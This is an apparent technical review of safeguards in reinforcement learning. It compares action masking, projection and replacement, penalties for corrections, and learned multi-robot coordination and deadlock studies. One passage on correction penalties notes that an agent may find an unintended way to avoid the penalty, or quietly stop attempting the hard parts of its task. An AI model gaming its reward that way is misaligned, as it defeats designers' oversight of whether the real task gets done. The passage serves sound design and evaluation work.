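During training, replacement earned more reward on average across the five algorithms than projection or masking, and it intervened less. But the ranking depends on the algorithm: in the tests shown here, masking ranked first with TD3 and last among the protected agents with continuous PPO. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks before drawing firm conclusions.

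They suggest that projection performs worse because it moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the agent may have very few safe actions left. Small rounding errors can then make the calculation fail to find any, so the designers need a failsafe controller or an earlier solution to fall back on.

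Replacement may also give the agent more reason than projection does to stop making unsafe proposals. According to formulas in the paper's appendix, under replacement every unsafe proposal in a given state leads to the same expected reward and next-state probabilities. If the replacement is random, an unsafe proposal is worth the average of the safe actions, so the agent gains by proposing a safe action that is better than average. With projection, an unsafe proposal is worth as much as the nearest safe action, which may be very good.

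In the quadrotor test, continuous PPO earned a reward of −0.27 when a failsafe controller replaced unsafe actions, compared with −0.39 when random safe actions replaced them. Discrete PPO did worse with the failsafe controller, earning −0.34 compared with −0.13 under random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues consider a failsafe controller with a penalty simple to build and among the best options overall. They see less need for one where designers can easily draw a random safe action, as with discrete actions.

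### Which action to learn from

The benchmark also compared learning from the proposed action with learning from the executed one. With discrete PPO and replacement, learning from the executed action lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised the share of corrected steps from 2% to 82%. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO generally need to learn from their own policy's actions.

TD3 can learn from data produced by other policies, and its reward hardly changed, from −0.19 to −0.18. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend learning from executed actions only with algorithms that can use such data. In general, they recommend learning from the proposed action and adding a penalty for corrections, which on average gave both replacement and projection their highest rewards and fewest corrections.

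The average combines very different results. The penalty reduced corrections from 46% to 2% for discrete PPO with projection, but had almost no effect on TD3. The table omits SAC with projection, for which the safeguard changed 49% of actions with the penalty and 52% without it.

### Masks for continuous actions

For discrete actions, a mask can check each action in turn. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing mask for continuous actions when they built their benchmark, so they designed a simple one. It rescales the whole range of actions to fit inside the safe range:

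masked a = (a − lowest) × (safe width / full width) + lowest safe

Any value the agent outputs then gives a safe action. If an action has several components, the calculation applies to each one separately. The full set of actions and the safe set must both be axis-aligned boxes with the same centre.

Suppose a robot can drive at any speed from −1 (backwards) to 1 (forwards), but a wall ahead makes speeds above 0.4 unsafe, so the safe range is −1 to 0.4. A mask that keeps the original range's centre can allow at most −0.4 to 0.4, so it also removes the faster reverse speeds, which are safe. This leaves 0.8 of the 1.4 safe units. In two or more dimensions, a box-shaped mask can exclude even more of the safe set if that set is slanted or rounded.

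Rescaling also changes actions that were already safe. If the robot's policy outputs 0.3 here, the mask turns it into 0.12, whereas in a state without a wall it stays 0.3. A discrete mask leaves the allowed actions unchanged.

The continuous mask performed well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. The mixed results reflect a weakness of this particular mask, so the benchmark provides little evidence about masking in general.

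A more flexible mask can measure from any point c inside the safe set. It keeps the direction from c to the proposed action and shortens the distance:

masked a = c + (distance from c to the safe edge / distance from c to the outer edge) · (a − c)

Both distances run along the line from c through a. For the robot facing the wall, let c be −0.3, the middle of the safe range. If the policy outputs 0.5, the mask gives −0.3 + (0.7 / 1.3) × 0.8, or about 0.13. An output of 1 becomes 0.4 and an output of −1 stays at −1, so the robot can use the whole safe range. The formula works for any convex safe set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), provided the designers can calculate its edge.

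Another option is to sample directly from the safe part of the policy's distribution. This is the continuous version of the masking formula given at the start, with an integral in place of the sum:

masked π(a | s) = π(a | s) / (probability that π proposes a safe action in s), for safe a

The mask sets the density of unsafe actions to zero. If 70% of the policy's proposals would be safe, it divides the density of each safe action by 0.7, so safe actions keep their meaning and relative probabilities. When the safe set has an awkward shape, it is hard to calculate that 70% or to draw samples without it.

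A 2024 paper by Stolz, Krasowski and others, *Excluding the Irrelevant*, develops continuous masking further. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, list it as a method that samples from inside the safe set. They note that such methods need a description of the safe set in advance, often one from which a program can quickly compute a centre or points on the edge. Projection can work directly with the constraints, which may explain why it remains common for continuous control.

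### Different proposals, same result

Projection has a side effect that Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. Suppose the parcel robot may drive at no more than 0.8 metres per second. Whether it proposes 0.9, 1.2 or 2, it drives at 0.8 and gets the same reward, so its experience does not show which proposal was closest to being safe.

This can stop the robot from finding a better action. Suppose it carries a wobbly load and would get the most reward by driving at 0.6. If its policy proposes 1.2, the filter lowers the speed to 0.8. Proposing 1.1 or 1.3 gives the same result, so the policy gets no indication that it should slow down. The filter keeps the robot safe, but the robot may continue to drive at 0.8.

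When an action has several components, this problem affects only the ones the filter changes. Suppose the robot proposes a forward speed of 1.2 and a turning rate of 0.3, and only the speed is too high, so the filter lowers it to 0.8. The robot can still learn whether to turn more or less, but it gets no information about its speed. If both values exceed their limits, it gets no information about either.

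### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of building projection into learning. Both use an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates the return. The machine executes the same corrected action either way, so the difference affects only learning.

When designers treat the filter as part of the environment, the critic evaluates the proposed action. Proposing a speed of 1.2 has the same consequences as proposing 0.8, so an accurate critic gives every speed above 0.8 the same value, and its slope there is zero. The actor learns by following that slope, so its proposal does not change.

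When designers treat the filter as part of the policy, it becomes the last layer of the actor, and the critic evaluates only executed actions. The critic can then learn that 0.7 is better than 0.8. But to change the proposal, the algorithm has to multiply the critic's slope by the derivative of the filter:

change in value per change in proposal = (slope of the critic at 0.8) × (derivative of the filter at 1.2)

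The filter's output stays at 0.8 when the proposal changes slightly, so its derivative is zero and so is the product.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same optimal value in every state, so neither limits what an ideal learner can achieve. For some algorithms, the two versions are also identical in practice. A2C (advantage actor-critic), for example, has a random policy and a critic that evaluates only states. It makes the same updates whether the designers treat 1.2 or 0.8 as the action, because the rewards and states are the same.

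The environment and policy versions differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy outputs one action and whose critic evaluates actions. In the environment version, the approximate critic may have a small slope where the true values are flat, and Markgraf and colleagues suggest that this error can help learning. In the policy version, the filter's derivative is exactly zero however inaccurate the critic is, so they expected aliasing to do more damage in this version.

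### How penalties and losses repair learning

In the environment version, designers can subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · (distance between proposed and executed action)²

With w = 1, the robot loses 0.16 for proposing a speed of 1.2 but only 0.09 for proposing 1.1, so the critic's values now increase towards the safe range. Once the robot proposes safe speeds, the penalty is zero and it can learn from the ordinary reward to slow from 0.8 to 0.6.

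A reward penalty does not solve the problem in the policy version, because the learning signal still has to pass through the filter. Designers can instead add the squared distance directly to the loss that the actor minimises, which moves the proposal from 1.2 towards 0.8. But Markgraf and colleagues point out that this loss depends only on the current correction and can push an action to the edge of the safe set but not inside it.

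One proposed alternative is a *penalty critic*, an extra network that estimates the discounted sum of all the penalties that will follow a suggested action. Suppose driving at 0.8 often puts the robot in a position where it needs another correction. The penalty critic can then rate 0.7 above 0.8, even though the filter would have allowed 0.8.

Markgraf and colleagues tested both versions on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and controlling a building's temperature while limiting the electricity bill. They trained each agent seven times and tried four values of w from 0.1 to 2. The table shows the results for TD3.

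| Task | Better version without a repair | Better repair for the policy version |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Policy, by a small margin | Penalty critic |
| Quadrotor | Environment | Penalty critic |
| Building energy | Environment | Penalty critic |
| Navigation | Environment | Distance loss |

Several training runs of the unrepaired policy version failed to settle on a good policy. Both repairs improved its results in all four tasks. In each task, at least one repaired policy version did at least as well as the environment version with a penalty.

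However, the policy version took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, because the algorithm has to calculate the filter's derivatives. The main comparison shows only the best of the four weights for each method, so a designer who has to choose a weight without trying several may get worse results. On the pendulum, large weights considerably reduced the performance of the environment version.

With A2C, the environment and policy versions gave identical results, as the theory predicts. The penalty helped clearly on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks and slightly on the building energy task. In the navigation task, every repair made the results slightly worse.

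### Blocking and penalising together

These studies support combining a filter or replacement rule, which ensures safety, with a penalty that trains the policy to need fewer corrections. If the parcel robot tries to drive into the stairwell, the safeguard stops it and the robot still receives a penalty, so it can learn from the mistake without falling.

The penalty can also be much smaller than one that has to prevent harm by itself. If it is too small, the robot keeps relying on the safeguard but remains safe. Designers can therefore choose a size that helps the robot learn, even if it does not outweigh every reward the robot could gain from a dangerous action.

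Penalties that grow with the correction seem to work better than constant ones. Markgraf and colleagues report that in a 2023 study by Markgraf and Althoff, agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none. They say *Safety Filtering while Training* (2025), by Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, confirmed this in experiments with real quadrotors. Proportional penalties distinguish between a proposal of 0.9 and one of 2, while a constant penalty only separates safe proposals from unsafe ones.

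As in the Snake experiments, training with both a safeguard and a penalty does not make it safe to remove the safeguard. In the quadrotor benchmark, continuous PPO with replacement still needed corrections in 10% of steps after training with a penalty. Even if a trained agent needs no corrections during a test, it may propose an unsafe action in a situation the test did not include.

A discrete mask prevents the agent from proposing unsafe actions, so there is nothing to correct. Krasowski and colleagues suggest studying whether it would help to tell a masked agent how much the mask has reduced its choices. The feasibility classifier from the previous section is another way to teach a masked agent about its limits, though it was tested on games.

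### When the penalty distorts the task

In principle, a correction penalty does not lower the best return an ideal agent can achieve. If the filter would change an action from 1.2 to 0.8, the agent can propose 0.8 itself and get the same result without the penalty. This assumes that the agent can predict exactly what the filter will allow and can propose exactly that.

Learning agents usually explore by adding random noise to their actions, so an agent that aims for the limit will often overshoot it and be penalized. Suppose a robot's reward at each step equals its speed, the filter limits the speed to 0.8, and noise changes each proposed speed by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all changes equally likely. Each correction by the filter subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward. The table shows the speed the robot should aim for.

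| Penalty per correction | Best speed to aim for | Steps corrected during training | Average speed during training | Speed after noise is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 or more | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.775 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.744 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A penalty of 0.10 works well here. Once the noise is off, the robot drives at the limit and needs no corrections. A penalty of 0.20 makes the robot 12.5% slower than necessary, with no gain in safety, because the filter already prevents speeds above 0.8. The right value depends on the noise and on how much reward the robot gets for speed, so designers would have to adjust it for each task.

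This is most likely to matter when the best actions are close to the limit. In the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles, penalties slightly reduced A2C's performance. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing safety against performance, and to A2C's already good results without a penalty. In the balancing tasks, the target position is well inside the safe set, so a penalty that pushes the agent away from the edge also pushes it towards its goal.

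A penalty can also change larger decisions, such as which route to take, when the agent cannot foresee the corrections. Suppose the parcel robot earns 10 by using a busy aisle, where people step out unexpectedly and the filter makes it brake three times on average. A longer route earns 8 and needs no corrections. With a penalty above about 0.67 per correction, the robot takes the longer route, even if the filter makes both routes equally safe. If both routes needed corrections, a high enough penalty may make it best for the robot not to move at all, since it needs no corrections while standing still.

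Krasowski and colleagues found that a constant penalty was enough in their two tasks, but warned that it could fail in others. An agent might find an unintended way to avoid the penalty, or learn a goal that fits the training situations but not later ones. Designers can look for these problems by measuring task performance separately from the number of corrections, since a falling correction rate may mean that the agent has learned to act safely or that it has stopped attempting the difficult parts of its task.

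## Simulations: deadlock among learning robots and vehicles

Researchers have trained robots in simulated warehouses, mazes and single-lane tracks where the robots can block one another. Most of these studies measure how often all the robots reach their destinations, and few count deadlocks separately from collisions. In a failed run, the robots may therefore have stood still, gone back and forth, or just needed more time.

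### Learned policies and rules in warehouse layouts

Müller's thesis compares learned policies with rule-based methods in seven simulated layouts where deadlock can occur. Four are small test cases built around features such as an aisle, corridor or passage. Two are warehouses, one with aisles in a fishbone pattern, and the last is a production site. Müller can create many versions of the same conflict by changing the starting points, goals and number of robots.

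Müller trained the robots with PPO and with IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the environment in parallel. In some setups, a central policy acted for all the robots. In others, each robot learned by itself, or the robots trained together but acted separately, for example by sharing one set of network weights.

Learned policies did better than rule-based methods in complex, congested layouts, particularly when the robots trained together and acted separately. In simple or spacious layouts, the rule-based methods remained competitive because they needed less computation. For the two warehouses, Müller reports success rates and the number of steps in successful runs. A method that solves only the easy cases can look fast, so the two measures need to be read together.

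### Vehicles that learned to stand still

In *Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for a Deadlock Capable Transport System* (2023), Müller, Reggelin and colleagues trained one to four guided vehicles on single-lane tracks. They used reinforcement learning because planners who write rules for a large system can easily miss rare deadlocks.

The vehicles carry goods from two sources to two processing stations, and from there to a shared exit at the end of a dead-end track. A vehicle can hold its position, drive forwards or reverse, but it cannot turn round. When one vehicle is in the dead end, any other has to wait outside or back out of its way. The design has no mask and relies on these rewards:

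| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Delivering a finished product | +1 |
| Picking up an item from a source | +0.1 |
| Placing it in the correct station | +0.1 |
| Each idle station, at each step | −0.01 for every vehicle |
| Collision | −1 for the oncoming vehicle |

While tuning the algorithm with two vehicles, the researchers found that many policies kept the vehicles still for the whole episode to avoid collisions. This earned about −20, as expected from the table, because the two vehicles each lose 0.01 per step for each of two idle stations over about 500 steps. The best settings earned −16.9 on average, only about 3 points better than standing still, and the worst earned −26.7.

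The discount factor, which worked best at around 0.95, helps to explain this. At 0.95, a vehicle that stands still for ever with both stations idle loses 0.02 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.4 in total, while the penalty for an immediate collision is 1. Until a vehicle has learned that deliveries bring rewards, it has little reason to risk a difficult manoeuvre.

The researchers then trained for longer with different numbers of vehicles. Two vehicles improved fastest and three improved somewhat, but the average reward for four hardly changed. In some episodes, four vehicles earned a reward of −26. Four stationary vehicles would earn about −40 by the same calculation, so the vehicles probably did some useful work in these episodes, but they could not repeat it consistently.

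Müller and colleagues conclude that their policy avoids both collisions and deadlocks. Their results support the claim about collisions better, because they observed that vehicles soon learned to avoid collisions but took longer to deliver goods reliably. The average rewards they report do not show how often vehicles blocked one another. They also describe a 2020 study by Sørensen and others, in which a learned routing policy for airport baggage worked alongside a deadlock-avoidance algorithm. It reduced deadlocks but did not eliminate them, and they became more frequent as baggage volume grew.

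### A mask for invalid moves and a penalty for blocking

Designers can also penalise a robot for blocking another. *PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) does this with robots that move on a grid and see only a 10 × 10 area around themselves.

During training, a mask limits the robots to valid moves. It excludes moves into walls and other robots, and it stops a robot from going straight back to the cell it just left, which discourages oscillation. An extra term in the training loss teaches the network which moves are valid. In tests, a robot that selects an invalid move stays where it is. Sartoretti and colleagues state that training this way was more stable than using negative rewards for invalid moves, but they give no measurements for the comparison.

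Two robots can still enter the same free cell at once, and the penalty for a collision is 2 points. The penalty is 0.3 for each move and 0.5 for each step of waiting away from the goal. Waiting on the goal has no penalty. All the robots receive 20 points when they are all on their goals at the same time.

With these rewards alone, a robot may reach its goal and stay there even if it blocks another robot. If it steps aside, waits one step for the other to pass and then returns, it loses 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1 points. The final 20 points could make up for that loss, but with a discount factor of 0.95 they are worth less than 1.1 if they are 57 or more steps away.

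The designers therefore subtract another 2 points when a robot stays on its goal and blocks a second robot. To detect this, the training program calculates the second robot's shortest path with and without the first robot on the map. The first robot counts as blocking if it leaves the second robot no path or makes the path more than 10 steps longer. In the example, avoiding one such penalty is enough to justify stepping aside.

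The robots also imitate a central planner's solutions in about half of the training episodes, and they train mostly on small, crowded maps. Removing the blocking penalty, the imitation or the crowded maps led to a worse policy, so the penalty helped but was not enough by itself. Sartoretti and colleagues also tried giving nearby robots a joint reward, which made no noticeable difference.

On a 160 × 160 map without obstacles, PRIMAL succeeded almost every time with up to 1,024 robots. On a small map full of obstacles, it began to struggle with more than 8 robots, while a central planner could handle 64. Usually all but a few robots arrived. A run succeeds only if every robot is on its goal before time runs out, so the success rate does not show how many failures were deadlocks.

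### Deciding who goes first

*PRIMAL3* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter, based on a method called priority inheritance with backtracking, that makes every executed joint move collision-free. Robots choose their moves in order of priority. If a robot tries to enter an occupied cell, the robot in that cell inherits the first robot's priority and must find somewhere else to go. If it can't, the first robot tries another move.

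This guarantees safety for one step at a time, but not progress. The original filter starts afresh at every step and takes no account of earlier delays, so it may hold back the same robot repeatedly. The new version calculates each robot's priority as

priority = w₁ · (steps since it was last on its goal) + w₂ · (learned priority) + w₃ · (distance to goal / number of free cells)

The three weights w are fixed. For a robot that has never reached its goal, the count runs from the start of the episode, so two robots that set off together and have not arrived have the same count. Only the learned priority and the distance can then rank one above the other. The count mainly raises the priority of robots still on their way over those that have already arrived, which helps when a parked robot is in the way.

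The new filter also uses more of what the policy has learned. If a robot's preferred move is unavailable, the filter tries the robot's other moves from most to least probable under the policy, so fewer decisions depend on arbitrary tie-breaking.

He and colleagues tested different versions with 64 robots in 32 × 32 mazes. They used the central planner in this table only during training.

| Version | Runs in which every robot arrived |
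|---|---|
| Full design | 93.5% |
| Original priority filter | 88.0% |
| No guidance from a central planner | 77.0% |
| No guidance and no communication | 48.0% |
| No guidance, communication or hand-designed map features | 23.5% |

The original and modified filters both prevent collisions, so the difference between 88.0% and 93.5% reflects better coordination. If this test used 200 mazes, like the main comparison, there were 24 failures against 13, too few to be sure how large the effect is. Communication made a bigger difference. It let robots share information with others whose planned paths overlapped their own, either in the same direction or in conflict.

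The planner's guidance addresses indecision. Near a bottleneck, a robot may have to keep yielding for several steps while another passes. If it yields with probability 0.5 at each step, it yields five times in a row only 3% of the time, compared with 59% at a probability of 0.9. During part of the training, the central planner therefore takes over from robots whose policies give no action a clearly higher probability than the others, and the network learns to give the planner's choice a high probability. Random choices can break a symmetrical standoff, as they did for the two storage machines, but here the robots have to stick to their decisions.

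Crowded mazes remained difficult. With 128 robots, all of them arrived in only about half of the runs, although nearly every individual robot reached its goal. Central planners given up to 30 seconds of computation per problem did better in these mazes.

### More livelock than deadlock

*Pairwise is Not Enough* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate count of deadlocks and livelocks for HMAGAT, a learned method. The robots learn to move by imitating a central planner, without reward penalties, and exchange information in groups instead of pairs. A filter like the one above prevents collisions.

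Jain and colleagues examined the robots that failed to reach their goals on a map called Dense Room. Of these, 3.4% were in a deadlock, 46.4% were in a livelock and 50.2% ran out of time. A monitor that only looked for stationary robots would have missed the livelocked ones, which keep moving without making progress. These are shares of the failures, so they do not measure how often robots get stuck overall. Deadlock would probably make up a larger share among vehicles that cannot reverse, because they have fewer ways to keep moving once they are stuck.

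He and colleagues tested HMAGAT with much larger teams, enlarging the map to keep the density of robots about the same. All the robots arrived in 83.5% of runs with 1,000 robots, but in only 25.0% with 10,000. PRIMAL3 succeeded in at least 95% of runs at every team size up to 10,000.

A tiny risk for each robot is enough to explain HMAGAT's decline. He and colleagues fitted a failure rate of about 0.0146% per robot. If failures were independent, the chance that all 10,000 robots arrive would be

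(1 − 0.000146)^10,000 ≈ 0.23

Failures are unlikely to be fully independent, since one jam can stop several robots, but the estimate is close to the measured 25%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of robots.

*Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) describes a simple way to detect livelock. It notes that robots whose policies choose actions without randomness often move back and forth between two positions. The method checks whether a robot that has not reached its goal has returned to a position it held in the last few steps. If so, it replaces the policy's output for that robot with a standard preference that involves no learning.

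The livelock check usually looks back fewer than three steps. Looking back two steps catches a robot that alternates between two cells, but not one that circles a block of four. A longer check could mistake useful moves for livelock. For example, in the eight-step solution for the lane with the passing bay, robot A returns to cell 3 four steps after it was last there.

### Handing the problem to a planner

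Designers can also leave ordinary driving to a learned policy and call a planner when robots get stuck. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, the policy controls continuous velocities without an action mask. Its reward increases as the robot approaches its goal and decreases when the robot collides, is about to collide, or chooses a velocity that would lead to a collision.

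When the system detects a deadlock, it draws a small grid around the robots involved, and a planner works out how they can pass one another. Each of these robots receives a short list of closely spaced waypoints, which it follows using the same learned policy. The other robots continue as before. The paper reports that task completion rose from very low to nearly universal, with far fewer deadlocks and collisions.

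This form of detection and recovery works only if the robots still have a way out, which the two that met face to face in the lane did not. The system also calls the planner when two robots are about to collide, so the number of calls is not a count of deadlocks.

In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022) leave all route planning to a conventional algorithm. Their agents learn only where each vehicle or picker should go next. A mask removes clearly poor destinations, such as shelves that hold nothing in a vehicle's current order. It also removes some useful choices, because it prevents pickers from going ahead to a shelf to wait for a vehicle.

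The learned policies achieved higher pick rates (order lines completed per hour) than several rules used in the industry. A mask on destinations cannot stop vehicles from blocking each other on the way. Krnjaic and colleagues identify crowding at the same location as a significant source of delay. Some of the researchers worked for Dematic, the warehouse-automation company that supplied one of the two simulators.

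### Coordination by exchanging messages

A soft penalty can also help robots decide who goes first, if they coordinate before they move. The method of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues learns separate reward and constraint values for the joint actions of each pair of agents. Before every move, the agents exchange several rounds of messages to look for the combination of actions with the highest total value.

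Suppose the two parcel robots are on either side of a free cell. Robot 1's parcel is worth 10 and robot 2's is worth 2. A collision has a constraint value of −1 but does not stop either delivery.

| Joint action | Reward value | Constraint value | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only robot 1 enters | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Only robot 2 enters | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
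| Both enter | 12 | −1 | 11 | 7 |

At λ = 5, robot 1 learns from the messages that the best total is 10 if it enters and 2 if it waits. For robot 2, the best total is 7 if it enters and 10 if it waits. Robot 1 therefore goes first, and the robots avoid both a collision and a deadlock without a fixed priority rule. At λ = 1, both robots enter and collide, because nothing forbids them from entering together.

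In the experiments, 3 to 10 agents had to spread out over the same number of landmarks without colliding. With three agents and λ between 0.05 and 1, the paper's text reports 70–82% coverage and 93–99% safety, but the coverage scale on its graph for three agents ends at 50%, so the true level is unclear. At any given collision level, the best settings of λ achieved at least as much coverage as five other learning methods. With ten agents, one of those methods came close at some settings, but its results varied more.

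Increasing the collision weight λ did not always make the agents safer. When λ was close to zero, they crowded around the same landmarks, which reduced coverage and caused collisions. When λ was 5 or above, they moved erratically to avoid predicted collisions and sometimes caused new ones.

The theory assumes that one agent's movement does not affect where another can go, and Amaya-Corredor and colleagues state that their test environment meets this condition. The assumption fails for robots in a narrow lane, because each can block the other. The experiments did not measure deadlock, so they do not show whether message passing would prevent it in such a lane.

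### The missing comparison

The table sets out what six of these studies restricted, penalised and counted.

| Study | Restriction on moves | Penalties | Deadlock reported separately from collisions | Ways to resolve conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | None | Collisions, idle stations | No | Waiting, reversing |
| Sartoretti and colleagues | Mask on invalid moves in training | Collisions, blocking, moving, waiting off the goal | No | Stepping aside, learned from penalties and imitation |
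| Jain and colleagues | Collision filter | None for the movement policy | Yes, with livelock | Priority, communication |
| He and colleagues | Collision filter | Not listed | No | Priority, communication |
| *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework* | None | Actual and predicted collisions | Yes | Local planner |
| Amaya-Corredor and colleagues | None | Collisions | No | Messages before each move |

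None of the six studies varies the mask and the penalty separately while measuring deadlock. They also differ in their maps, learning methods and the information available to the robots, so comparing their results cannot separate the mask's effect on deadlock from the penalty's.

The evidence comes almost entirely from simulation, and none of it comes from a fleet in everyday operation. Sartoretti and colleagues ran two physical robots alongside two and later three simulated ones in a mock factory. A study by He and colleagues used eight physical robots, first alone and then with 92 virtual ones. These demonstrations show that the policies can control real machines, but are too small to measure rare deadlocks.

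A suitable experiment would train the same algorithm with every combination of the following:

- **Mask:** none, a mask against collisions, or one that also keeps every goal reachable.
- **Penalty:** a small cost per step only, an added penalty for collisions, or penalties for both collisions and blocking.

The lane with the passing bay would be a good starting point, because a program can list all its joint states and find those from which the robots can still reach their goals. Researchers could then test the trained policies with exploration turned off. If each robot's choice depends only on the current joint state, any repeated state means that the robots are in a deadlock or a livelock, and the reachability check would show whether they could still reach their goals.

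Theory predicts that the collision mask will leave some deadlocks, and that the reachability mask will remove only those that are impossible to escape. The experiment would show how far a blocking penalty reduces the rest, and whether it still helps when combined with the reachability mask. Researchers would need about 430 independent test runs per combination to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if failures fell from 12% to 6.5%, as they did between the two filters in PRIMAL3. They would also have to repeat the training with several random seeds, since one unlucky training run could otherwise determine the result.
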